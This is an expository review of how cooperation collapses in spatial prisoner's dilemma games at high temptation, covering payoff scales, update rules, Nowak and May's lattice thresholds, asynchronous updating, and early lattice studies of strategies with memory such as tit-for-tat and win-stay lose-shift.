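# The collapse of cooperation in spatial games at high temptation to defect, and what strategies with memory change

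## The games, the lattice and the strategies

Spatial games are models from evolutionary game theory, the study of how behaviours spread or die out depending on their payoffs. Players occupy the sites of a lattice or another network, play a game such as the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours, and then tend to copy neighbours who did well. Biologists, physicists and economists use these models to study how cooperation can last among individuals who would each gain by not cooperating. Martin Nowak and Robert May started the field in 1992, when they showed that cooperators on a lattice can survive by forming clusters. Later studies mostly agreed, but found that cooperation shrinks as the temptation to defect rises, and eventually vanishes or nearly vanishes.

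Nearly all of this work gave each player one fixed move. A cooperator cooperated with every neighbour in every round, and a defector with none, whatever the neighbours had done before. In *Incipient Cognition Solves the Spatial Reciprocity Conundrum of Cooperation* (2011), Vukov, Santos and Pacheco objected that such fixed behaviour is almost impossible to imagine in many species, and added that nobody had taken this into account. That was an overstatement, because Szabó and Fáth, in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a long review for physicists, had already listed lattice studies from 1994 onward whose players responded to a neighbour's last move. The objection still raises the question of whether cooperation collapses because temptation is high or because the players remember nothing. The answer depends on what "temptation", "memory" and "cooperation" mean in a given model, and authors use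 each word in more than one sense.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the temptation to defect

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns the reward R if both cooperate and the punishment P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns the temptation T and the cooperator earns the sucker's payoff S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. A player then earns more by defecting whatever the partner does (T instead of R, or P instead of S), but both players earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. For repeated play, authors usually add the condition 2R > T + S, so that two partners can't earn more by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating. The public goods game, in which a group pays into a common pot, extends this conflict to more than two players.

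In a well-mixed population, where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, defection wins. Szabó and Fáth show this for players with fixed moves. Let a fraction ρ of the population cooperate, and let each player meet z random partners. The average incomes of cooperators and defectors are

U_C = z[Rρ + S(1 − ρ)]

U_D = z[Tρ + P(1 − ρ)]

and the difference, U_D − U_C = z[(T − R)ρ + (P − S)(1 − ρ)], is positive for every ρ. If strategies that earn more spread faster, ρ falls to zero from any mixed starting point. The number of partners makes no difference to the outcome, because cooperators and defectors draw their partners from the same pool. A lattice removes exactly this feature. Cooperators who sit together meet more cooperators than defectors do, and may earn more in spite of the lower payoff in each single game.

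Most modellers want to vary fewer than four payoffs. Adding the same constant to all four, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change their ranking, so modellers commonly set R = 1 and P = 0, which leaves T and S. They then fix S in one of two ways.

Nowak and May use the weak prisoner's dilemma, in which R = 1, S = P = 0 and T = b, so only b can vary. The dilemma is weak because a player facing a defector earns nothing whether they cooperate or defect. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, point out that these payoffs lie near the border with the snowdrift game, a milder dilemma in which cooperating with a defector earns more than mutual defection. *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (2025) still uses the weak dilemma, on a square lattice with 1 < b ≤ 2.

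The other scale comes from the donation game, in which a cooperator incurs a cost c to give the partner a larger benefit b, so that R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0. Vukov and colleagues normalise the game by setting b − c = 1. The reward is then 1 and the temptation is b, as in the weak dilemma, but the sucker's payoff is 1 − b, which falls as the temptation rises. Other authors prefer to quote the cost-to-benefit ratio c/b, which equals 1 − 1/b under this normalisation.

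| Temptation b (with b − c = 1) | Sucker's payoff S = 1 − b | Cost-to-benefit ratio 1 − 1/b |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09 | −0.09 | about 0.08 |
| 1.33 | −0.33 | about 0.25 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 20 | −19 | 0.95 |

The table matters because "high temptation" has no fixed meaning. *Topological traps in evolutionary games* (Segovia-Martin, 2026) uses the phrase for the weak dilemma on a lattice when b is at least 5/3. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) gives 0.95 as an example of a high cost-to-benefit ratio, which corresponds to a temptation of 20.

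The same b also describes different games on the two scales, so a critical temptation measured on one cannot be carried over directly to the other. In the weak dilemma, a cooperator with two cooperating and two defecting neighbours earns 2 at any temptation. In the normalised donation game, the same player earns 2 + 2(1 − b), which is 1.34 at b = 1.33 and 0 at b = 2.

The meaning of b varies between papers. In papers that hold the cost fixed, b is the benefit and raising it makes the dilemma milder, while on the normalised scale b is the temptation and raising it makes the dilemma harsher. For example, Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe (2023), in *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory*, study donation games in which the benefit is 3 or 10 times the cost. Dividing all payoffs by the benefit minus the cost gives temptations of 1.5 and about 1.11, so the game with the larger benefit is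 easier for cooperators. The meaning of "cost-to-benefit ratio" varies too. *Pink-noise dynamics in an evolutionary game on a regular graph* (2023) uses the term for the number r in a game with payoffs 1, −r, 1 + r and 0. This r equals the temptation b minus 1, so at b = 2 it is 1, whereas the ratio in the table is 0.5.

### The lattice and the update rules

The usual lattice is a square grid whose opposite edges join, so no player is at a border. *Effects of Space in 2 × 2 Games* (Hauert, 2002) describes the two standard neighbourhoods. In the von Neumann neighbourhood, each player has four neighbours, to the north, east, south and west. The Moore neighbourhood adds the four diagonal neighbours, making eight. Some models, including Nowak and May's, also let each player play one game against itself, which favours cooperators. For comparison, researchers often run the same game on a random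 regular graph, where every player has the same number of neighbours but the links are random.

In each round, players play the game with all their neighbours and add up their payoffs. A player may then change strategy. Under synchronous updating, all players revise at once, as in a species whose generations do not overlap. Under asynchronous updating, players revise one at a time in random order, and a generation consists of as many single updates as there are players. When players copy neighbours, their next move also depends on players outside their neighbourhood, because each neighbour's payoff depends on that neighbour's own neighbours. Hauert counts 13 sites that affect a player's next move in the von Neumann case and 25 in the Moore case.

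Four update rules account for most of the literature.

Unconditional imitation is the simplest update rule. Each player copies the strategy of its highest-earning neighbour if that neighbour earned strictly more than the player did, and otherwise keeps its own. The rule involves no randomness, so the starting pattern determines every later one.

Noisy imitation, or the Fermi rule, brings chance in twice. Player x picks one neighbour y at random and copies y's strategy with probability

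P(x copies y) = 1 / (1 + exp[(U_x − U_y)/K])

where U_x and U_y are the two incomes and K is the noise. With K = 0.4, the value that Vukov and colleagues used, x copies a neighbour who earned one unit more with probability 0.92, an equally successful neighbour with probability 0.5, and one who earned a unit less with probability 0.08. As K grows the choice approaches a coin toss. As K shrinks towards zero, x copies the chosen neighbour if and only if that neighbour earned more, leaving ties aside. This limit still differs from unconditional imitation, because the neighbour in question is a random one and not the best.

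A value of K means little unless the payoffs are also given. Roca and colleagues, who write the rule with β = 1/K and call β the intensity of selection, note that rescaling the payoffs changes this intensity. Halving every payoff has the same effect as doubling K, and averaging income over four neighbours instead of summing it has the same effect as multiplying K by four.

In death-birth updating, a randomly chosen player drops its strategy and copies a neighbour's. Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*, give each neighbour a weight exp(βf), where f is that neighbour's income, and make the chance of being copied proportional to the weight. The player's own income has no effect. If four neighbours earned 2, 1, 1 and 0, the player copies the highest earner with probability 0.53 at β = 1 and 0.2525 at β =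 0.01, compared with 0.25 for a random choice. The smaller β is close to weak selection, the limit in which payoffs only slightly affect who is copied. Wang, Li and Szolnoki (2026), in *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity*, explain that theorists favour this limit because it allows accurate formulas, whereas exact calculation at stronger selection is feasible only on special networks such as stars. Most other work relies on simulation.

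Under myopic best response, a player does not copy a neighbour but works out what each available strategy would earn against the neighbours' current strategies, and switches to the better one. In a strict prisoner's dilemma between players with fixed moves, the better one is always defection. Models therefore often add noise here too, so that a player sometimes makes the worse choice. In the donation game the lattice then has no effect, because changing from cooperation to defection saves the cost c in every game, whatever the neighbours do. The probability of cooperating is therefore the same at every site. With four neighbours, b = 1.33 and K = 0.4, it is about 3.6 percent, both on a lattice and in a well-mixed population. This no longer holds once players have strategies that respond to one another.

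The rules also differ in whether a strategy that nobody plays any more can return. It can under best response but not under copying alone, so a population of pure defectors who only copy one another never changes. Modellers who use imitation get round this by adding copying errors or mutation, which occasionally gives a player a random strategy. In the model of Vukov and colleagues, a player who copies a neighbour's strategy changes its numbers by small random amounts with standard deviation σ = 0.005. The choice of rule is therefore a substantive assumption. Roca and colleagues complained in 2008 that researchers had combined so many rules with so many networks that in most cases nobody could tell whether the network, the rule or the combination had produced a reported effect.

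### Strategies with and without memory

A player with an unconditional strategy either always cooperates or always defects. A reactive strategy is a pair of probabilities (p, q), where p is the probability of cooperating if the partner cooperated in the last round and q is the probability of cooperating if the partner defected. A memory-one strategy also depends on the player's own last move, so it has four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of the last round. The outcomes are usually listed as CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own move first.

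| Strategy | Reactive form (p, q) | Memory-one form (CC, CD, DC, DD) |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Always cooperate | (1, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| Tit-for-tat | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| Generous tit-for-tat | (1, q), with q > 0 | (1, q, 1, q) |
| Win-stay lose-shift | none | (1, 0, 0, 1) |

A tit-for-tat player repeats the partner's last move. A win-stay lose-shift player, also known as Pavlov, keeps the last move if it earned one of the two higher payoffs, T or R, and changes it otherwise. (Some authors also give the name win-stay lose-shift to an update rule, under which players change strategy whenever their income falls below a set level.)

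Tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift respond differently to an action error, in which a player mistakenly does the opposite of what the strategy prescribes. If one of two cooperating tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the partner defects in the next round while the first player returns to cooperation. They then swap moves every round until another mistake breaks the pattern. If one of two cooperating win-stay lose-shift players defects by accident, both defect in the next round, receive the low payoff P, and therefore go back to cooperating.

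The rule that makes that repair possible also causes losses against defectors, and these losses grow with temptation. Against a partner who always defects, a tit-for-tat player loses once and defects from then on. A win-stay lose-shift player tries cooperation again every second round. In the normalised donation game, it earns (1 − b)/2 per round on average, which is −0.5 at b = 2 and −9.5 at b = 20.

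A memory-n strategy gives a probability of cooperating for every possible history of the last n rounds. There are 4ⁿ such histories, which makes 16 for two rounds and 64 for three. If each probability must be 0 or 1, there are 16 memory-one strategies and 65,536 memory-two strategies. Sun and colleagues distinguish these from reactive-n strategies, which depend only on the partner's last n moves. A full description also includes an opening move. The opening hardly matters in long games with errors, but it determines every later move when two tit-for-tat players make no errors.

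Because a player on a lattice has several neighbours, it also matters whether the player can treat them differently. With partner-specific memory, each link has its own history. In the model of Vukov and colleagues, a player with four neighbours makes four decisions per round, and may cooperate with three of them while refusing to cooperate with a fourth who defected. In the model of Sun and colleagues, each player applies one rule to all neighbours, but the moves can still differ because the game on each link runs separately. A player who cannot treat neighbours differently must make the same move towards all of them, so punishing a defector also hurts the cooperators nearby.

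### Two uses of memory

Memory can affect whom a player copies as well as how the player moves. Glynatsi and colleagues noticed that standard models treat the two differently. Players typically remember one round when they choose a move, but they compare strategies using exact average payoffs over many rounds and partners. In Glynatsi and colleagues' own model, set in a well-mixed population, players always use reactive strategies, but the payoff information they use for copying varies from the full average to the result of the last round alone.

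Lattice models with payoff memory often give players a long record of earnings but only unconditional strategies, so that they cooperate or defect regardless of what others have done. The record alone can change which strategy looks better. For example, a defector in the weak dilemma with b = 1.5 exploits three neighbours in one round and earns 4.5. The neighbours then turn to defection, and the defector earns nothing in the next round. A cooperator nearby earns 2 in both rounds. A player who compares only the latest incomes prefers the cooperator, by 2 to 0, while one who averages over both rounds prefers the defector, by 2.25 to 2. Neither the defector nor the cooperator has reacted to anybody. Such a study may describe its players as having memory, but it doesn't test what would happen if they could withhold cooperation from those who had exploited them.

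### Measuring cooperation

When players always cooperate or always defect, the natural measure of cooperation is the share of cooperators. Segovia-Martin, for instance, divides the number of sites that hold a cooperator by the total number of sites. This measure loses its meaning when strategies are conditional, because a tit-for-tat player is neither a cooperator nor a defector. Vukov and colleagues therefore report the share of moves that are cooperative.

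The share of cooperative strategies and the share of cooperative acts are equal when each player's move is fixed, but can differ widely otherwise. Suppose everyone uses the same reactive strategy, cooperating with probability p after the opponent cooperates and q after the opponent defects. The formulas in Szabó and Fáth's review imply that the long-run share of cooperative acts is then q/(1 − p + q), provided that p and q are not exactly 1 and 0. With p = 0.99 and q = 0.01, which is very nearly tit-for-tat, players cooperate only half the time because they keep retaliating after accidental defections. Raising q to 0.33 increases the share to 97 percent, although both populations consist entirely of reciprocators.

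The timing of the measurement also matters. Hauert let a lattice of 51 by 51 players settle for 24 generations and averaged over the next 24. Roca and colleagues later judged this more than ten times too short for update rules that involve chance. Vukov and colleagues discarded 10,000 generations and averaged over 100,000.

Authors also disagree about when cooperation has failed. Studies of unconditional players under noisy imitation usually look for the temptation at which the last cooperators die out. Vukov and colleagues, comparing neighbourhoods of different sizes, report the temptation below which more than half of all acts are cooperative, and Sun and colleagues also use a threshold of one half. Wang and colleagues explain that theorists of weak selection ask whether the strategy of a single cooperator among N − 1 defectors has a better than 1/N chance of taking over the population.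 If 40 percent of acts on a lattice are cooperative generation after generation, cooperation has survived by the first standard but failed by the second.

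## Nowak and May's lattice and the first collapse, 1992 to 1994

Earlier explanations of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma mostly relied on partners who meet repeatedly, remember what happened and respond to it. In *Necessity and Chance*, the written version of a lecture from January 1994, May argued that few real organisms meet these conditions. He and Nowak therefore gave their players no memory and asked whether living next to the same few neighbours was enough to keep cooperation going.

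Each site of Nowak and May's square lattice holds one player with an unconditional strategy. In each round, a player plays the weak prisoner's dilemma once with each of the eight surrounding players and once with itself, and adds up the nine payoffs. Then all players update at once by unconditional imitation. Self-play gives each cooperator one extra point per round and gives defectors nothing. May thought self-play was reasonable if each site holds an organised group, though it makes little sense for a single animal.

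A cooperator's score is always a whole number, and a defector's is always a whole multiple of b, so a small rise in temptation changes the outcome only when some multiple of b passes a whole number, as when 5b passes 9 at b = 1.8. In May's account, the two most important thresholds are b = 1.8, below which large clusters of defectors shrink, and b = 2, above which clusters of cooperators no longer grow. Between them, clusters of both kinds grow into each other's territory, collide and break up. The pattern keeps shifting, but the share of cooperators stays close to 0.318 from nearly all starting patterns. *Spatial interactions on a grid*, a textbook chapter, provides a program that lets readers watch this happen in a rebuilt version of the model, with b = 1.85 and 90 percent cooperators at the start.

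Nowak and May estimated the cooperators' average share, 0.318, for one special start, a single defector at the center of a very large lattice of cooperators. Defection then spreads symmetrically, and the region it has reached is a straight-edged square whenever the number of rounds is a power of two. Between these moments the region grows at its corners, and cooperators enter along its sides. If s is the fraction of the way from one power of two to the next, cooperators hold roughly 4s(1 − s)/(1 + s)² of the region. Averaging this over s from 0 to 1 gives 12 ln 2 − 8, or about 0.318. May said he did not know why the estimate also works for the irregular patterns that grow from random starts.

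### The threshold worked by hand

The thresholds follow from counting neighbours. Consider a 3 by 3 block of cooperators in a lattice of defectors.

| Player | Income without self-interaction | Income with self-interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator at the centre | 8 | 9 |
| Cooperator in the middle of a side | 5 | 6 |
| Cooperator at a corner | 3 | 4 |
| Defector facing the middle of a side | 3b | 3b |
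| Defector facing the end of a side | 2b | 2b |
| Defector diagonally outside a corner | b | b |

Segovia-Martin works through the case without self-interaction. The best-placed defector faces the middle of a side, touches three cooperators and earns 3b. Its highest-earning cooperative neighbour earns 5, because the centre is two steps away. The defector therefore switches to cooperation if 5 > 3b, or b < 5/3. The defectors facing the ends of the side compare the same two incomes, so they switch under the same condition. The block therefore grows when b < 5/3.

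When b is between 5/3 and 8/3, neither the defectors nor the cooperators change strategy. Each of the eight outer cooperators touches the centre, which earns 8, more than the 3b that a defector beside the block can earn. Above b = 8/3, all eight outer cooperators switch to defection in a single round. The centre, now alone, earns nothing and switches in the next. Szabó and Fáth give the same two limits for any solid rectangle of cooperators at least three sites wide, since a cooperator on a longer edge still earns 5 and the defector opposite still earns 3b.

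Self-interaction adds 1 to every cooperator's income and leaves the defectors' incomes unchanged. The block now grows if 6 > 3b, so the threshold moves from 5/3 to 2. It decays only if 3b > 9, so the upper limit moves from 8/3 to 3. This is why cooperators spread up to b = 2 in Nowak and May's original paper, while cooperation collapses near b = 1.67 in later papers that leave out self-interaction.

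The lower end of the shifting range comes from the corners of a defector cluster. A defector at the corner of a large square of defectors touches five cooperators and earns 5b. The cooperators around that corner have neighbours one step further out who touch only cooperators and earn 8. Defection spreads at the corner if 5b > 8, or b > 8/5. Along the straight sides, defectors earn 3b and the cooperators facing them earn 5, so the defectors retreat as long as b < 5/3. Both kinds of cluster can therefore grow when b is between 8/5 and 5/3. With self-interaction the conditions become 5b > 9 and 3b < 6, which gives Nowak and May's range of 1.8 to 2, three times as wide. *Evolutionary Dynamics* (Nowak, 2006) reports a cooperator share of about 0.30 in the range without self-interaction.

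At a temptation of 1.85, nearly a third of the players cooperate when self-interaction is included, compared with about one in 20,000 in Segovia-Martin's simulations without it. The shifting range also depends on the shape of the neighbourhood. Nowak found it between 4/3 and 3/2 when each player has four neighbours, and found no such range on a hexagonal lattice.

### Random starts and the census of 2026

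These calculations show what a solid block does once it exists, but not how often one forms. Segovia-Martin counted the surviving clusters of cooperators on a lattice of 100 by 100 players without self-interaction, where each player started as a cooperator or a defector with equal probability. He ran the model 1,000 times for each value of the temptation to defect, stopped every run after about 100 rounds, and had a program classify the clusters by shape. He did the same on a random regular graph with eight links per player.

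| Temptation b | Share of cooperators, lattice | Share of cooperators, random regular graph |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.945 | 0.914 |
| 1.10 | 0.937 | 0.917 |
| 1.20 | 0.897 | 0.499 |
| 1.40 | 0.824 | 0.211 |
| 1.50 | 0.901 | 0.071 |
| 1.55 | 0.883 | 0.003 |
| 1.60 | 0.430 | 0.002 |
| 1.65 | 0.209 | 0.003 |
| 1.67 | 0.0002 | 0.004 |
| 1.80 | 0.00005 | 0.004 |
| 2.00 | 0.000008 | 0.0003 |

Up to b = 1.55, cooperation on the lattice moves up and down between 0.82 and 0.95, and then it collapses. At low temptations, a web of thin lines of defectors keeps cooperation below 1. A defector in a line one site wide touches six cooperators and earns 6b, more than the 5 earned by the cooperators next to it, so it never switches. Those cooperators do not switch either while the row behind them earns more than 6b, which holds for b < 4/3. Above 4/3, the line widens to three sites. The defectors in its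 outer rows then touch only three cooperators each, earn 3b, and go back to cooperating. Nowak observed lines that pulse in this way at b = 1.35. Cooperation survives at these temptations without punishment because defectors who spread end up next to one another and lower each other's earnings.

Segovia-Martin calls the collapse near 5/3 kinetic, meaning that it depends on which clusters form and grow, not on whether a solid block could survive. At b = 1.65 a solid block still grows, yet cooperation has already fallen from 0.88 to 0.21. He attributes the fall to looser, irregular clusters, which spread most of the cooperation at lower temptations but stop expanding from about b = 1.60. Above 5/3, every surviving group of cooperators is a solid rectangle of at least 3 by 3. At b = 1.67 the 1,000 runs ended with a total of 226 such rectangles, so fewer than one run in four kept any cooperators.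 At b = 2 there were eight rectangles.

Blocks are rare at the end, although 3 by 3 squares of cooperators are common at the start. A given square starts out full of cooperators with probability 1/512, so a lattice of 10,000 sites has about 20 such squares on average. Most of them are destroyed because stray cooperators nearby, who soon die out themselves, first raise the incomes of the defectors around the block. At b = 1.67, a defector with five cooperating neighbours earns 8.35, more than the centre of the block, so the block's outer cooperators copy the defector instead. A defector facing the middle of a side already has three cooperating neighbours. If each of its other five neighbours cooperates with probability one half, it has at least two more in 81 percent of cases. Just below b = 1.6, it would need at least three more, which happens in 50 percent of cases.

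The kinetic explanation fits the first part of the collapse better than the last. Between b = 1.66 and 1.67 cooperation drops about a thousandfold, from 0.209 to 0.0002, and here solid blocks do lose their ability to grow. They can still survive, as Segovia-Martin stresses, but a cluster that cannot grow contributes only nine or twelve cooperators to a lattice of 10,000. His figure for b = 1.65 also partly reflects the length of the runs. The lattices still contained some 65 unfinished clusters on average when he stopped the runs, and Nowak's share of about 0.30 at the same temptation suggests that cooperation would have risen further.

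On the random regular graph, cooperation declines much earlier, from 0.92 at b = 1.10 to 0.64 at 1.15 and 0.07 at 1.50. The graph has almost no short loops, so cooperators have no straight edges along which to advance side by side. The few cooperators that survive at high temptation are mostly in stars, each consisting of a hub and its eight neighbours, all cooperating. The hub earns 8. Its neighbours earn only 1 each but copy the hub, while the defectors further out are not connected to the hub and so cannot copy it. An isolated star therefore neither grows nor shrinks at any temptation below 8. Above b = 1.67, these stars leave the random graph with more cooperation than the lattice, though both levels are well under 1 percent. The lattice has a large advantage only at temptations where clusters can still grow.

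### Dependence on the starting state

Because players only copy one another, every later cooperator descends from those present at the start. A lone cooperator among defectors earns nothing and disappears after one round. The survival of cooperation therefore depends on how many cooperators start out next to one another, and this number falls steeply as cooperators become rarer. The probability that nine given adjacent sites all hold cooperators is 1 in 512 when 50 percent of players start as cooperators, and one in a billion when 10 percent do.

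Szabó and Fáth report simulations on a lattice of a million sites without self-interaction. At b = 1.35, where the pattern soon freezes or alternates between a few states, the final share of cooperators varied with the initial share. The final share did not vary this way at b = 1.65, inside the shifting range, although repeated runs gave widely scattered results when cooperators were scarce at the start. Nowak likewise states that the final share depends strongly on the starting conditions outside the range from 8/5 to 5/3, while most starting conditions lead to the same mixture inside it.

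The collapse at 5/3 therefore depends partly on the random start. Suppose a modeller fills a quarter of the 100 by 100 lattice with a solid 50 by 50 square of cooperators and the rest with defectors. At b = 1.70, or even b = 2.5, no site ever changes strategy, so the share of cooperators stays at 25 percent. With the same payoffs and rule, Segovia-Martin's random starts give a share of about 0.02 percent at b = 1.70. A critical temptation measured from a random start shows whether cooperation can spread from small groups, but cooperation that is already established may last at much higher temptations.

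### Updating one player at a time

In *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993), Huberman and Glance of Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory raised a different objection to the model. They argued that societies rarely have a clock that makes everyone change strategy at the same instant. People and animals act at different times, often on late or incomplete information, so a simulation of them should update players one at a time.

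Huberman and Glance repeated one of Nowak and May's simulations with both kinds of updating, starting with a single defector at the centre of a 99 by 99 lattice of cooperators. With simultaneous updating, they obtained the same symmetrical pattern as Nowak and May, and cooperators were still present after 217 generations. When players updated one at a time, using the same imitation rule, everyone was defecting within about a hundred generations. They added that this always happened if the starting state contained even one defector. They concluded that the results cast doubt on the claim that territory favours cooperation, and on the idea that the share of cooperators tends towards a universal constant.

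The simulation they repeated used a value of b between 1.8 and 2, and counting neighbours shows why timing is decisive in that range. On a long straight edge between cooperators and defectors at b = 1.85, with self-interaction, each defector earns 3b, or 5.55, and each cooperator opposite earns 6. If all players update together, the whole row of defectors switches to cooperation, and the edge moves forward and stays straight. If one defector switches alone, the defectors on either side of it touch four cooperators instead of three and earn 7.4. Their highest-earning cooperating neighbours earn 7, so they keep defecting, and the player who switched copies them at its next turn. A defector at a corner earns 5b, or 9.25, which is more than any cooperator can earn, so defectors can still advance from corners even when updating one at a time stops cooperators from advancing along straight edges.

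Nowak, May and Sebastian Bonhoeffer answered in 1994. They let players update one at a time, placed them irregularly instead of on a grid, and gave less successful neighbours some chance of winning a site. According to May, cooperators and defectors still coexisted over a broad range of temptations under each of these changes. He conceded that the symmetrical patterns need perfect symmetry and strict rules, but said they had no direct biological significance. He also thought it too extreme to say that simultaneous updating is never realistic, since many problems in biology do not involve continuous time.

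Nowak later gave an example against the claim that one defector is enough to end cooperation. Without self-interaction, at b = 1.59 and with one player updating at a time, a single 3 by 3 block of cooperators spreads through a lattice of defectors. At this temptation, just below 8/5, a defector at a corner earns 7.95, slightly less than a cooperator with eight cooperating neighbours. Defectors therefore have no advantage at the corners, and cooperators do not need perfectly straight edges. The two results are compatible because the collapse from a single defector occurs at temptations above 8/5.

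Huberman and Glance showed that the most striking results of 1992, the endlessly shifting patterns and the steady cooperator share of 0.318, depend on simultaneous updating. Their word "always" was too strong, because they based it on a temptation at which cooperators were already in the minority. Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May showed that cooperation without memory can survive without simultaneous updating, but only at a lower temptation. Nowak notes that random timing roughens the borders between clusters, and that rough borders favour defectors.

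Huberman and Glance also found that cooperation recovered if players updated one at a time but compared out-of-date scores, and that longer delays led to more cooperation in the end. The old scores affect only whom players copy, not how they move.

Most later researchers followed Huberman and Glance in using asynchronous updating, which Wang and colleagues describe as the mainstream approach. It is usually combined with noisy imitation, which removes the frozen patterns and therefore the dependence on the starting state. It also lowers the temptation at which the last cooperators die out, to about 1.07 in one standard case with four neighbours.

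## The first conditional strategies on lattices, 1994 to 1999

Players with memory were studied on lattices before 1992. In 1984 the political scientist Robert Axelrod took the strategies from his computer tournament, which tit-for-tat had won, put them on a grid and let players copy their most successful neighbour. Kirchkamp (1995), in *Spatial Evolution of Automata in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, recalls that most of the strategies that survived also did well when every player met every other. A few did only moderately well in that setting but scored well against themselves, and on the grid they formed clusters where they mostly met their own kind. Nowak and May then used players without memory, and several groups reintroduced memory between 1994 and 1999.

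When neighbours play many rounds before anyone copies a strategy, a modeller has to decide how to time play and learning. In Axelrod's version, everybody learned at the same moment and then started again with no memory of earlier rounds. Kirchkamp thought this unrealistic and made the timing of both random. In each period two neighbours played with probability one half, and a player kept a strategy for 20 to 28 periods, which allowed roughly 10 to 14 games with each neighbour. Neighbours still remembered how a player had behaved before it changed strategy. Each player used one small automaton, a rule with one or two internal states, but could be in a different state towards each neighbour. In about 60,000 simulations, Kirchkamp found that cooperation persisted under random timing when players could treat neighbours differently, unlike when they treated all neighbours alike. Huberman and Glance's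 objection to synchronous updating therefore applied less to models in which players had memory. Physicists took up partner-specific memory only in 2011 and 2014.

### Tit-for-tat against constant defection

*The Evolution of Cooperation in a Lattice-Structured Population* (Nakamaru, Matsuda and Iwasa, 1997) describes the simplest of these models and the only one that yields formulas. The model has two strategies, tit-for-tat and always defect, and uses the payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. After each round the same two neighbours play again with probability w, so a game lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. Players make no mistakes.

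Payoffs affect survival in this model, whereas in Nowak and May's they affect who gets copied. Players die one at a time, and a player with total score B dies at the rate exp(−aB), where a = 0.2(1 − w) keeps death rates comparable between short and long games. A copy of a randomly chosen neighbour then fills the site, regardless of that neighbour's score.

In a well-mixed population with these payoffs, tit-for-tat can resist a few defectors if w exceeds 0.5, which means an average of more than two rounds. It can never invade a population of defectors, because a rare tit-for-tat player meets almost only defectors and loses the first round to each.

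On a ring of 500 players with two neighbours each, the outcome was different. Long runs of each strategy soon formed, and after that only the players at the borders between runs could change. A tit-for-tat player at a border has one neighbour of each kind, as does the defector opposite. Adding up their expected scores shows that the tit-for-tat player earns more, and so lives longer, if

1/(1 − w) > (T − S)/(R − P)

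The right-hand side is 2.5 rounds for the payoffs used, which corresponds to w = 0.6. In the simulations, tit-for-tat always died out below this value of w and always took over above it, whether it started with 10 percent of the sites or 90. Even a single tit-for-tat player can survive, with a probability of 12.5 percent at w = 0.8 according to the formula that Nakamaru and colleagues derived.

They also tested whether equations could replace the simulations. The usual shortcut, the mean-field approximation, tracks only the overall share ρ of tit-for-tat players and treats every neighbour as a random draw from the population. It failed on the ring, where it predicted that tit-for-tat could resist invasion only if w exceeded 0.78 and could never invade.

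Pair approximation tracks both ρ and m, the probability that a neighbour of a tit-for-tat player also plays tit-for-tat. The change in ρ depends on groups of three, such as a tit-for-tat player between a defector and another tit-for-tat player. Pair approximation estimates the frequency of that group as ρm(1 − m), treating the two outer players as independent given the middle one. This leaves two equations in two unknowns. At a random start m equals ρ, but m rises quickly as clusters form, so tit-for-tat players can be rare overall and still mostly have one another as neighbours. On the ring, the equations give the correct threshold of 0.6.

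On a square lattice with eight neighbours, pair approximation predicts that tit-for-tat dies out when w is below 0.49 and wins from any starting share when w is above 0.77. Between these values, the result depends on the starting share. Simulations on a 100 by 100 lattice broadly agreed. At w = 0.6, tit-for-tat took over in all 50 runs when it started with 70 or 90 percent of the sites, and lost when it started with half or fewer. Rare tit-for-tat players could invade once w passed about 0.7. The middle range is partly an effect of the lattice's size. On an infinite lattice, each strategy would dominate some regions by chance, and the movement of the borders between regions would then determine the outcome, whatever the starting shares.

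Spatial structure helped tit-for-tat when it was rare but hindered it when it was common. Once common, tit-for-tat needs w above 0.6 to resist defectors on the ring, but only above 0.5 in a well-mixed population. Nakamaru and colleagues attribute the difference to spite. A defector who lowers a neighbour's score shortens that neighbour's life, and may then fill the empty site with its own copy. In a well-mixed population, the defector gains no such advantage from the harm.

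### Mistakes, forgiveness and longer memory

Tit-for-tat does well in that model partly because nobody makes mistakes. Lindgren and Nordahl (1994), in *Evolutionary dynamics of spatial games*, had already studied players on a lattice who sometimes make the wrong move, with mutations that can lengthen a strategy's memory. According to the summary in Doebeli and Hauert (2005), *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*, always cooperate, which uses no memory, did much better on the lattice than in a population without spatial structure, and often beat tit-for-tat. Win-stay lose-shift was the most successful of the deterministic memory-one strategies.

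Mistakes explain much of this. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, two tit-for-tat players who occasionally err spend equal time in all four outcomes and average 2.25 per round. Two unconditional cooperators, or two win-stay lose-shift players, average nearly 3. Defectors can exploit both of these strategies, but on a lattice they can exploit only the players at the edge of a cluster.

Lindgren (1996) also tried games with a fixed number of rounds. The partner cannot retaliate against defection in the last round, so both players do best to defect there. The same reasoning applies to the round before, and so on back to the first, which makes constant defection the only equilibrium. When he added spatial structure, populations usually did not evolve to constant defection.

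Brauchli, Killingback and Doebeli extended the comparison in *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured populations* (1999). They allowed every stochastic memory-one strategy and ran the same evolutionary process on a lattice and in a randomly mixed population. More cooperation evolved on the lattice. Win-stay lose-shift and more generous variants of it, which sometimes cooperate when the strict rule would defect, were very successful there. Evolution was also much less chaotic on the lattice than in the mixed population.

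Lattices favour forgiveness among reactive strategies too. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, generous tit-for-tat does best in a well-mixed population when it forgives one defection in three, but on a lattice the best rate is about two in three. In a well-mixed population, that much forgiveness would let constant defectors take over. A defector would get 5 in two thirds of its rounds with forgiving players and 1 in the rest, an average of 3.67, while the forgiving players would get only 3 with one another.

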